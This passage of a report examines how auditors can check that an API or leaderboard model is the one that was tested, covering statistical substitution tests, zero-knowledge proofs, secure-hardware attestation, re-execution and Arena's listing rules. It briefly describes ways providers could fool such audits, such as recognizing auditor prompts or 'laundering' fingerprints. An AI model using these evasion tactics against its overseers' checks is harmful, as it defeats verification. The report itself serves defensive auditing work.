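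Real giveaways are rarely perfect, though. API-TAIL has to allow for several odd answers from honest hosts, and its results follow the 1/ρ² rule quite closely. When Gemma-4-26B-A4B replaced the larger Gemma on short answers, 100 requests gave a power of 56% at 10% substitution. At 5% substitution, 200 requests gave only 29%, and 400 gave 51%. Halving the share of substituted requests roughly quadrupled the number of requests needed for similar power, as the rule predicts.

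### Closed models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. An auditor of a closed model therefore needs another source of trusted answers. If the auditor is checking a reseller, the developer's official API can supply them. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the official API to find questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model consistently gives the same number, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one.

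The auditor stores the official API's answers to a set of questions, puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the disagreements. The reseller fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than the official API's own new answers do. Among 16 commercial models, Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and had no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. In simulations, they detected a 15% substitution rate 95% of the time. When they tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, 7 failed. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the reference answers had been collected.

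This method works well for catching a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the official API serves the same model that Arena or a safety tester received. Factual questions may also be poor at distinguishing a developer's own variants. SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, differed far more in refusal rate than in knowledge.

Many hosted reasoning models show users only a summary of their reasoning along with the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes putting a watermark in that summary. Before launch, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of favoured words, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor can check whether the word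 counts in a published summary fit the named model, using only the summary and the key.

At a 1% false alarm rate, this method caught 97.5% of substitutions on general questions and nearly all of them on mathematics and code. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the detection rate on mathematics to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case.

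The provider also has to take part, so this is less of an outsider's test than the others. The watermark is evidence only of which model wrote the summary. If separate systems write the summary and the answer, the named model could produce a correctly marked summary while a cheaper model answers the question.

A determined provider can defeat some output tests, for example by recognizing the auditor's prompts and treating them differently. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their test against a host that knows exactly how it works. Providers willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence through secure hardware or cryptographic proofs.

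### What Arena could do with stored answers

Arena can check this more easily than most outsiders because it receives answers from the tested model before launch. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date, so Arena would not need the model's weights. During private testing, it could send each variant 25 fixed prompts ten times and store the 250 answers with the settings used. After launch, it could buy access through an ordinary customer account, send the same prompts and run the model equality test.

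Answers that Arena has stored from ordinary battles are harder to use, because voters' prompts vary and most have only one answer from a given variant. Arena could borrow the ranking idea from Zhu and colleagues and reverse the roles. It would send each old prompt to the public endpoint 19 times, then rank the stored answer among all 20 by some feature, such as length. If nothing has changed, the stored answer is equally likely to take any position, whichever feature Arena uses.

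With 200 old prompts, this would take 3,800 queries. By chance, the stored answer would be the longest in its group for about ten prompts, give or take three. If it were the longest for 40, the tested variant would almost certainly be wordier than the released model. A match in length would be only weak evidence that the two models are the same, so Arena would want to rank the answers by several features and adjust for the number of tests.

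Outsiders could have tried something similar on Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, using the battles that Arena published and the weights that Meta released. But they would have had to guess the experimental version's system prompt, and a wrong guess could by itself have made the outputs differ.

Routine checks would need a low false alarm rate. If Arena tested all 427 entries on its text board every month at a 5% false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 21 each month. If it used a 1% rate and independently retested every flagged entry at the same rate, it would wrongly confirm a change about once every two years. A confirmed alarm would still show only that the endpoint had changed, so Arena would have to ask the developer why or collect new votes.

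### Moonshot's checks of its hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, already runs public checks of this sort on companies that host its open-weight Kimi models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. It measures how often the host's responses match Moonshot's on when to call a tool, and the share of tool calls in the correct format.

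Moonshot set the pass mark by testing its own API against itself. Repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking had an average agreement score of about 76%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. In November 2025, NovitaAI fell just short with 72.2%, and Chutes scored 68.1%. Chutes' copy called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 cases, compared with 1,958 for the official API. Several hosts that passed on agreement still formatted about one in seven calls incorrectly.

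A model with the right weights can still give bad results if the software running it handles prompts incorrectly. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with an earlier Kimi K2 model. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. This was mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text. After fixes to the prompt template, valid calls rose to 1,007 and agreement with the official API reached 83.6%, above the 80% pass mark for that model.

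Moonshot released a broader set of checks alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, so the new suite first checks whether a host enforces the right ones. It then tests image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can expose compression damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models so they can fix faults before launch, and it plans a permanent public ranking of hosts.

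Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard, so the grades aren't neutral. But it publishes half of the tool-call test set and the code to run it, which lets a host dispute a bad grade. According to the vLLM post, Moonshot's API corrects malformed tool labels in the conversation history and prevents the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. Neither safeguard is part of the downloadable weights, so a tool-use score earned on the official API partly reflects software that customers of another host may not get.

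## Can a provider prove that the tested model is the one it serves?

Output tests are of little use to a customer who buys access to a closed model from its own developer. If the developer cooperates, it can supply stronger evidence, ranging from a published fingerprint, which takes almost no computing, to a mathematical proof, which takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a developer enters ten variants of a closed model called Heron for private testing on Arena. Variant 7 scores highest, and Arena publishes its score at launch. The developer would save money by serving variant 3, which is smaller, under the name Heron.

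### A fingerprint published before the test

A commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint that ties a developer to one set of model weights without revealing them. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string.

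Heron's developer would publish ten hashes before testing, and Arena would list the winning score next to variant 7's hash. If an auditor later asked to see the tested weights, the developer couldn't pass off another file as variant 7. The developer also couldn't hide how many variants it had entered, if Arena tested only variants with published hashes.

But a hash doesn't show which weights produced an answer. A developer that runs its private variants on its own servers could publish the hash of variant 7 and answer Arena's prompts with a different model. After launch, it could print the same hash on Heron's product page and serve variant 3, and the hash would still be a valid hash of variant 7.

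Requiring matching hashes is also stricter than many customers need, because even light compression of the weights changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that secure hardware compress the model and sign a statement linking the original's hash to the copy's. The statement shows where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

### Proving the computation

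A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, in this case the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to published test results. One of the abuses they wanted to prevent closely resembles Heron's. A vendor tunes a model for safety, reports the safety results, and then serves the untuned model because it performs better. Their method has four steps:

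1. **Commit.** The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and publishes H(W), the hash of its weights W.
2. **Compute.** The model answers a test question x in the usual way, which gives the answer y.
3. **Prove.** A program takes W, x and y and produces a file π, the proof that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into y.
4. **Check.** Anyone can verify π against x, y and H(W) without having W.

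The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 for every question in a benchmark and publishes the proofs, so anyone can calculate the score. A further proof can cover the scoring, so that the individual answers stay private. After launch, a customer can demand a proof for an answer they received. If it contains the same hash as the benchmark proofs, the same weights can produce both the customer's answer and the benchmark answers.

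Checking is much quicker than repeating the computation because of a property of polynomials. The proving program encodes the computation in polynomials, and any error produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million and the checker picks a random point from 2^124 possibilities, an incorrect computation passes with probability about 2^−104. Real systems combine many such checks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the overall probability that an incorrect computation passes at about 2^−103 for one recent system.

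Producing the proof was the bottleneck in 2024. The language model that South and colleagues used had only 250,000 parameters, and a single token took 2,781 seconds to prove, or about 46 minutes. The program also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Two systems from November 2026 work at a very different scale:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
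| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes | One token |
| Sable (Solberg), 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No | The whole reply, including random word choices and where it stops |
| FlashProve (Anthropic), 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | Yes | By default, one token after a passage of 1,024 |

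Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic demonstrated it on a compressed copy of Meta's downloadable Maverick. If Meta had committed to the weights of the experimental version before entering it on Arena, proofs made with the downloadable weights would not have matched that commitment.

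The table's figures for FlashProve come from Solberg, whose own system competes with it. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks whether the next token is the committed model's most likely one. One such check is weak evidence. If variant 3 agreed with variant 7 on the most likely token 80% of the time, a single check would have a 20% chance of exposing it, and 20 checks on different replies would have about a 99% chance. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Anthropic also proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, but the software that implements the protocol has only had ordinary testing.

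Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg found that converting Qwen3-32B lowered accuracy on 1,319 mathematics problems by only 1.7 points, but raised the number of answers that opened in a step-by-step style from 92 to 527. Arena's voters could easily notice that change, so Heron's developer would have to enter the whole-number version on Arena as well as sell it.

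### What a proof costs, and when to ask for one

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The two ratios aren't directly comparable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that FlashProve's is relative to the time a model takes to read text, which is shorter per token than the time it takes to write.

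A developer could afford these prices much more easily for a test than for a whole service. If Heron were the size of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable proofs for 3,000 Arena answers would cost less than $200. Proving both answers behind each of the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text board would cost about $1.2 million. But a developer would need more than 40 times as much computing to prove every reply it sent to customers.

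Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, and Heron's developer would need something like FlashProve instead. At the speed in the table, running one default FlashProve check on each of 3,000 answers would take about eight hours on one GPU.

South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer at once and produce a proof only when a customer challenges the reply. If Heron's developer had used variant 3, it would need to show that variant 7 could have written the same text. That requirement is weak if the developer can choose the random numbers used to pick the model's words, since variant 7 could then have written almost anything. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a number the customer supplies.

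South and colleagues concede that a later proof shows only that the provider has a model able to produce the reply, not that it used that model at the time. This limitation matters less for a challenged reply, because the developer still has to run variant 7 and so saves money only on replies that nobody challenges. If the developer used variant 3 for 5% of requests, a random challenge would expose it at most one time in 20. A customer paying 6.4 cents per challenge would therefore need a reward of at least $1.28 per success to break even.

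Another way to save is to prove only random pieces of the computation. If a share σ of the pieces is wrong and the checker examines k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If 10% of the computation is wrong (σ = 10%) and 50 samples are checked (k = 50), the chance of detection is 99.5%. More samples are needed if the provider can quietly discard bad draws and try again, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts. FlashProve-Next checks 315 samples by default, which reliably catches a provider only if at least half of the computation is wrong. A provider could skip slightly less than half every time and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work.

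Unlike the whole-number systems, FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its ordinary arithmetic, which is an important advantage. However, it is the work of one independent researcher, and proving a reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster sampling method. Committing to the whole computation of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. But each proof contains some of the weights, which Heron's developer would be unlikely to accept.

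Companies are beginning to sell such proofs. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable limits each conversation to 16,000 tokens for now and calls its speed measurements alpha results.

### Trusting a chip

Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program and data it is running. The hardware isolates the program in an enclave, whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code is public.

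Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to link a test to later conversations. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends it the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test, then signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. This signed record goes into a public log. After release, another enclave loads the model and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Otherwise, it signs every reply along with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result.

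Under this scheme, Heron's developer could not load variant 3 into an enclave configured for variant 7. It could still serve variant 3 from an ordinary machine, but those replies would lack a valid signature. The protection works only if customers' software checks for one.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud enclaves, which have no GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since running on the same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B in the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates.

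That is practical for everyday use, at least for a model that fits on one GPU. Leading models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the secure mode did not support using several together.

Cai and colleagues also explain how attestation can work when outsiders have never had the weights. The program in the enclave checks that a model name always goes with the same hash. Customers can't calculate Heron's hash themselves, but they can see whether it changes and whether it matches the one beside Heron's Arena score.

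Customers have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider. This is probably an improvement for Heron, because the hardware maker has no obvious interest in Heron's ranking. Amazon's enclaves would be less convincing evidence about Amazon's own Nova models.

Enclaves have also had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that observe a chip's side effects, interfere with it while it runs, or confuse its memory addresses. They suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so a forger would have to break all of it. But a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the weights. Song objects that attestation is tied to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

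### Running the request again

Someone who has the weights can instead repeat a random sample of requests, which takes less computation. The provider has to record each prompt, the settings and the random seed (the number from which the computer derives its random choices).

However, the same model can give different replies to the same prompt even when the provider is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. A GPU may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Such a small difference can occasionally change one word, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

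One solution is to make every run identical. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, a similar program for running models, have adopted a method for this. LLM-42 itself generates text normally, checks it with a fixed order of operations, and goes back to correct any mismatch. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system built to give bit-for-bit identical results however the server groups its requests. It runs at a speed comparable to ordinary systems when most of the work is generating text rather than reading prompts.

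*EigenAI* (2026) describes a verification service that relies on secure hardware and on repeated runs producing identical output. Others can repeat a disputed request, and a difference of even one bit counts against the provider. *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact comparison requires the same device and software on both sides. If the GPUs differ, the checker has to tolerate some numerical noise.

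*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, does this with the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. The provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the activations for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the weights over the finished text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the words at once. In the published experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

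A provider might still generate a reply with variant 3 and then run variant 7 over the text to obtain a valid fingerprint, which Song calls "laundering". To catch this, the checker also has to test whether variant 7 would have produced those words with the recorded seed.

Random re-runs need far fewer samples than output tests. If the developer used variant 3 for 5% of replies and each re-run identified the model reliably, re-running 32 random replies would give an 80% chance of catching it. Comparing accuracy scores took 10,000 questions in the earlier example. The provider must hand over its fingerprints before it learns which replies the checker will pick.

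### Leaving a copy with a third party

Heron's customers can't do these re-runs because they don't have the weights or the hidden system prompt. The simplest arrangement is for a third-party custodian to hold a copy of both. Before private testing, the developer would deposit all ten variants with the custodian, which would record their hashes and answer Arena's prompts from its own machines. After launch, the custodian would buy access to Heron through ordinary accounts, obtain the seeds and fingerprints for the replies, and repeat them with variant 7, which would show a mismatch if the replies had come from variant 3.

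This requires no new mathematics or special chips. The custodian runs the test itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's claim about which variant Arena ranked. The custodian needs enough hardware to run the model, but only for the test and a small sample of later replies.

The main obstacle is trust. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Checks on real customers' conversations would also expose private prompts. Customers have to trust that the custodian is competent and would report a client that pays its fees. Encrypting the deposited weights so that they can be decrypted only inside an enclave would reduce the risk of theft, but it would again mean relying on the chip maker. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* covered confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation as ways to check AI systems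 without unrestricted access to their weights.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom customers have to trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The developer had fixed these weights by a certain date | The developer, for everything else | One hash | No link to any answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights can produce this answer | The cryptography and the checking software | 41–50 times the computation for Sable (which doesn't hide weights), 70–95 times for FlashProve | Applies to a whole-number version of the model |
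| Attestation | A secure chip ran this program with these weights | The chip maker | 3–15% of throughput on one GPU (Cai and colleagues); 48 times the price without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Attacks on the hardware |
| Re-execution | The sampled answers fit the weights | Whoever repeats the requests | Less than one normal run per sampled answer | The checker needs the weights, prompts and seeds |
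| Third-party custody | The test and later checks used the same weights | The custodian | Hardware for the test and the sample | Theft of the weights, exposure of prompts |

For a closed model today, attestation is probably the best compromise if the model fits on the available secure hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to the test itself and to occasional challenges. Even a commitment on its own is worth publishing, because all the other methods need one and the developer can't backdate it.

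### What identical weights leave open

As Mercor's tests of Claude Fable 5 suggested, a service can get worse without any announced change to its weights. Several parts of it can cause this:

- **The system prompt.** OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before it could restore the old weights.
- **Routing.** A proof about Fable 5's weights doesn't apply to a blocked question that Claude Opus answered.
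- **The reasoning budget.** Heron could earn its score at the highest setting and reach customers at the lowest.
- **Filters.** A proof about the main model doesn't cover a separate filter model.
- **Updates.** A proof for one reply in May is no evidence about a reply in June.

Song adds several ways to save money, such as dropping earlier parts of a conversation or returning a stored answer to a similar request. FlashProve-Next therefore commits the provider to much more than the weights, including number formats, hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the conditions for ending a reply. It covers external filters and reasoning summaries written by other models only if the provider makes a separate commitment for each.

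Suppose Heron's developer claims that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. To support this for the product on sale, a proof would have to cover:

1. the full route from request to reply, with every model, filter and added instruction, and the rule for choosing between models;
2. the test questions, the scoring program and every run, so that the developer can't leave out the bad ones;
3. the settings for each customer's reply, including the reasoning budget and the source of randomness;
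4. the dates on which each configuration was in use, in a log that the developer can't rewrite.

Attestation comes closest to covering the first item, because an enclave can hash prompts, filters and routing rules along with the program. A zero-knowledge system would need a proof for every model on the route and for the rules that connect them.

South and colleagues warn that, even then, every proof would be valid if the developer had trained the model to excel on the chosen test.

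Keeping the proof current after each update would take the most work. When Anthropic changed which biology questions Fable 5 answers itself, a full proof of its behaviour would have required a new commitment and a new run of the biology tests, even if every weight in Fable 5 had stayed the same.

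## Which rules bind a ranked model to the released one, and do they work?

Under Arena's 2026 rules, a developer that wants a score published before launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, but doesn't have to prove it cryptographically. Arena can remove a model if the two turn out to differ, but it doesn't explain how it would detect a difference, and its changelog records no removal for this reason.

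### The rules before Maverick

Arena published its first policy in March 2024. Under the version updated on 31 May (LMSYS, 2024), the leaderboard accepted only models with downloadable weights, a public API or a public service such as a chatbot. That version already allowed private testing, which ended when the rating settled or the developer withdrew the model.

If the developer released "that model" during the test, Arena would immediately switch to its procedure for public models. The policy did not define when a released model counted as the one tested. A developer could take "that model" to mean the same weights, or just the same product name with different tuning.

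Read literally, the listing rule should have prevented the experimental Maverick from being listed as an open-weight model, because Meta never offered its weights for download. But Meta had released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, and Arena did not require developers to show that the model on the leaderboard was the one they had released.

### What changed after April 2025

After the Maverick affair, Arena promised to update its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed developers to test multiple variants before release. Arena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that others could reproduce it.

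This version did require some endpoints to be "version-controlled and remain static" while they were on the leaderboard. This was the clearest rule against changing a model, but it covered only third parties, meaning companies that build a service on models that may come from other developers. Third parties also had to disclose which models they used. Neither requirement applied to a developer serving its own model, as Meta had done.

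On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for the scores of released models that it had tested anonymously before their release. The tag covers more models than the "provisional" label Arena had promised after *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but it stays only until a model has "enough" fresh votes, and Arena doesn't state how many that is.

The tag warns readers that a score may change, but it doesn't commit Arena to discarding the private votes.

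### The written promise

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 include a route to the leaderboard that the mid-2025 version lacked. A developer can have a score published before its official launch if Arena's users can already chat with the model directly. The developer must meet three conditions:

- It announces publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It confirms in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release.
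- It keeps the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days.

If the developer breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model until it can be re-evaluated. For the second condition, this happens when the released model is found to differ from the tested one, but Arena doesn't specify who decides this or what evidence is enough. It also doesn't define "identical", which could cover only the weights or also the system prompt, filters and reasoning budget.

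The written promise applies only to early listing. A developer that tests ten variants privately and then launches one through its own API doesn't have to sign anything. Arena then collects fresh votes after launch, which are better evidence than a signature if Arena uses the same endpoint as customers. But the rules also let Arena list a score, tagged as preliminary, based on votes from before the release, and those votes are relevant only if the released model is the same as the variant tested.

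The April rules also let a provider choose the system prompt for a public model, so it could keep its promise about the weights and still give the model different instructions on Arena than it does for customers.

Arena's later 2026 rules no longer contain that permission, which is an improvement, but removing it doesn't ban the practice. Arena doesn't state which system prompt it uses instead, and a developer that hosts its own model could still add hidden instructions.

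The later rules are tighter in other ways. Arena now lists only first-party models that are available to the global public, so a model offered only through an API in one country no longer qualifies. A developer using the early route must also provide the 30 days of access through open weights, a public API or a public service. The April wording might have allowed a private endpoint for Arena.

Neither 2026 version contains the old requirement that an endpoint remain static. Developers must keep a newly launched model available for 30 days, but no listed rule bars them from changing it during that time.

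### Removals on record

Arena's changelog goes back to July 2025 and lists no model removed because its tested and released versions differed. Arena records retirements separately on GitHub, so such a removal could have happened without appearing in the changelog.

Arena's changelog records two removals of models from boards in June 2026. On 18 June, Arena retired Meta's Muse Spark from the Code board without giving a reason. On 24 June, it retired Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus-preview from the Vision board and listed qwen3.7-plus. The second change looks like a routine replacement, and it is good practice because the released model got its own entry rather than inheriting the preview's.

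Under both 2026 versions of the 30-day rule, Arena will remove a newly launched model if its API does not stay open for at least that long. Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 after three days, but the changelog lists no removal, and Arena added the model to another board during the outage.

Arena had good reason to be lenient, since Anthropic was responding to a government order. But the rule has no exception for such orders, so Arena appears to use more discretion than the rule's wording suggests.

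Arena corrects entries more often than it removes them. For example, it renamed grok-4-fast, and it replaced the Cosmos3 scores after changing hosts. A correction can be more useful to readers than a removal, provided Arena explains what changed.

Today's rules would probably have made the Maverick episode easier to settle by leaving less room for a dispute about interpretation. Meta could not honestly have confirmed that its experimental version was identical to the downloadable one. Someone would still have had to notice the difference, as readers did in April 2025.

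### The five recommendations

Singh and colleagues sent Arena five recommendations before they published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena has adopted the one about listing retired models and has partly addressed the one about sampling. It has not accepted the two that would most restrict private testing.

Singh and colleagues' most far-reaching proposal was to publish every variant's score permanently, including those of private variants, with no right to retract. They also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested. Arena still publishes results only for publicly available models, and a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model mid-test. Arena now rules out retraction for models that are already public. Once such a test begins, neither side can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

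Singh and colleagues also proposed a public cap on private variants, such as three per developer at a time. They wanted the cap to apply to the whole company because outsiders can't verify the type or size of a model behind an API. Arena declined, and the 2026 rules still set no limit except the platform's capacity.

The rules limit private testing across the whole platform. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore write at most 40% of the answers in battles. But the rules don't prevent one developer from taking up most of that share.

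The third recommendation concerned retirements, which had affected open models more than proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the bottom 30% of models in each of three groups: proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source. Arena promised to explain retirements more clearly but did not promise to retire an equal share of each group. It may now retire a model that is no longer accessible, has a newer version, or has cheaper and strictly better competitors. Arena presents these only as examples, so it can retire models for other reasons too.

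Arena's reluctance to adopt quotas is understandable, because a quota could remove a good proprietary model while keeping a weaker open one, and users would get worse answers. But Singh and colleagues reasonably object to using price as a criterion, since prices change and an open model can cost different amounts on different hosts.

For fairer sampling, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to use a formula from its own founding paper. It favours pairs of models whose results are still uncertain:

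chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had, and V is the estimated variance of its win rate. The expression measures how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same V, Arena would draw the one with 100 battles about 31 times as often as the one with 1,000.

Arena defended showing the best models more often. Its current rules describe the chance of drawing a public model as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. They don't mention the formula.

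In July 2025 Arena also improved how it reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling. The change widened the uncertainty intervals and produced more ties, which represents models with few votes more accurately. It doesn't address developers' unequal access to users' prompts.

Arena adopted the last recommendation, a public list of retired models. It began recording them on 15 June 2025, and the 2026 rules keep the commitment. Singh and colleagues also wanted regular reports on sampling rates and on all tested models, but the rules don't provide for these. The rules also omit the mid-2025 promise to publish every vote behind the leaderboard. Arena now promises to release "a fraction of the data", which may or may not include all the votes.

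### The case for private testing

Arena's defence of private testing is stronger than the dispute over retraction suggests. Arena argues that early feedback benefits users as well as developers, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Private testing lets Arena's users try models in development, and code names keep those models anonymous before launch.

There is also a reasonable case against publishing every private score. By around its second anniversary, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. Listing those tests could have made the leaderboard about three quarters longer, with many entries for models that readers couldn't use. Developers might experiment less if every failed variant became public, which could leave customers with worse models.

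But a score that is useless for choosing a product can still help readers interpret another score. Readers who knew that a released model was the best of 27 variants could allow for luck in its score. Arena could print the number of variants beside the released model's score and keep the unreleased ones off the leaderboard. Arena already has that number, and publishing it would reveal little about a developer's plans.

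### Arena as a business

In 2024 Arena depended entirely on gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits, which LMSYS said came with "no strings attached". In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on feedback from Arena's users. IT之家 notes that Arena is free for individual users.

Constantin reports that Arena's revenue reached an annualized $100 million by June 2026, or about $8 million a month, more than three times the level in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring.

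Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Both had also invested in companies whose models Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

TechCrunch (2026) introduced an interview with two of Arena's founders by asking how they could build a neutral benchmark "when the companies they're ranking are also their backers". Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that the laboratories competing on the public board also pay for private testing, which can make the ranking look biased even if Arena scores them correctly.

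The usual reply is that Arena sells credibility. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena's paid service relies on the same votes and methods as the public leaderboard, so favouring paying customers would reduce the value of the product they buy.

This is a good reason to doubt that Arena engages in the crudest form of corruption, selling a higher rank. If customers learned of such a sale, Arena could lose its reputation and much of its revenue. There is also no public evidence that a payment has ever changed a score.

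The argument is weaker for the rules. Developers collectively benefit from a credible leaderboard, but each also wants a high score and the freedom to hide low ones. A cap on variants or compulsory publication could reduce demand for private testing, and because customers pay by use, a large laboratory that disliked a new rule could quickly cut its spending. Credit rating agencies also depended on their reputations before 2008, yet they gave top ratings to many risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

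Arena's record since it began selling evaluations is mixed. It added the preliminary tag the month sales began, and its 2026 rules include the written promise. But it still let developers test many variants and keep the results private. It may have done so to protect its customers' interests, or because it sincerely believes that private testing improves models, a view it stated before it had a paid product.

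### How other rankings check identity

ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis avoid part of the problem by running tests themselves. When they use an endpoint available to any customer, they don't need a promise that the model will be released. If they test a model before launch, they still depend on the developer to release the same model.

Within a week of o3's release, ARC Prize relabelled the version it had tested, and Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath score. Neither could make OpenAI withdraw its December claims, but both made the difference between those claims and the released model visible.

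Artificial Analysis uses detailed model names, so readers know which settings they would need to reproduce a score, but the names don't prove that an endpoint runs the named weights.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has a stricter rule for products that aren't yet on sale. The benchmarks mostly measure how fast computer systems train or run specified AI models, so the tested product is usually hardware and software rather than a set of weights. A company can enter a system as a "preview" if it commits to submitting it later as an available product, usually in the next round. The available system must perform at least as well, allowing for noise. If it performs worse, or if the company doesn't submit it, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. Competitors also review one another's submissions before publication.

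| Arrangement | Who checks identity | When | Consequence of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
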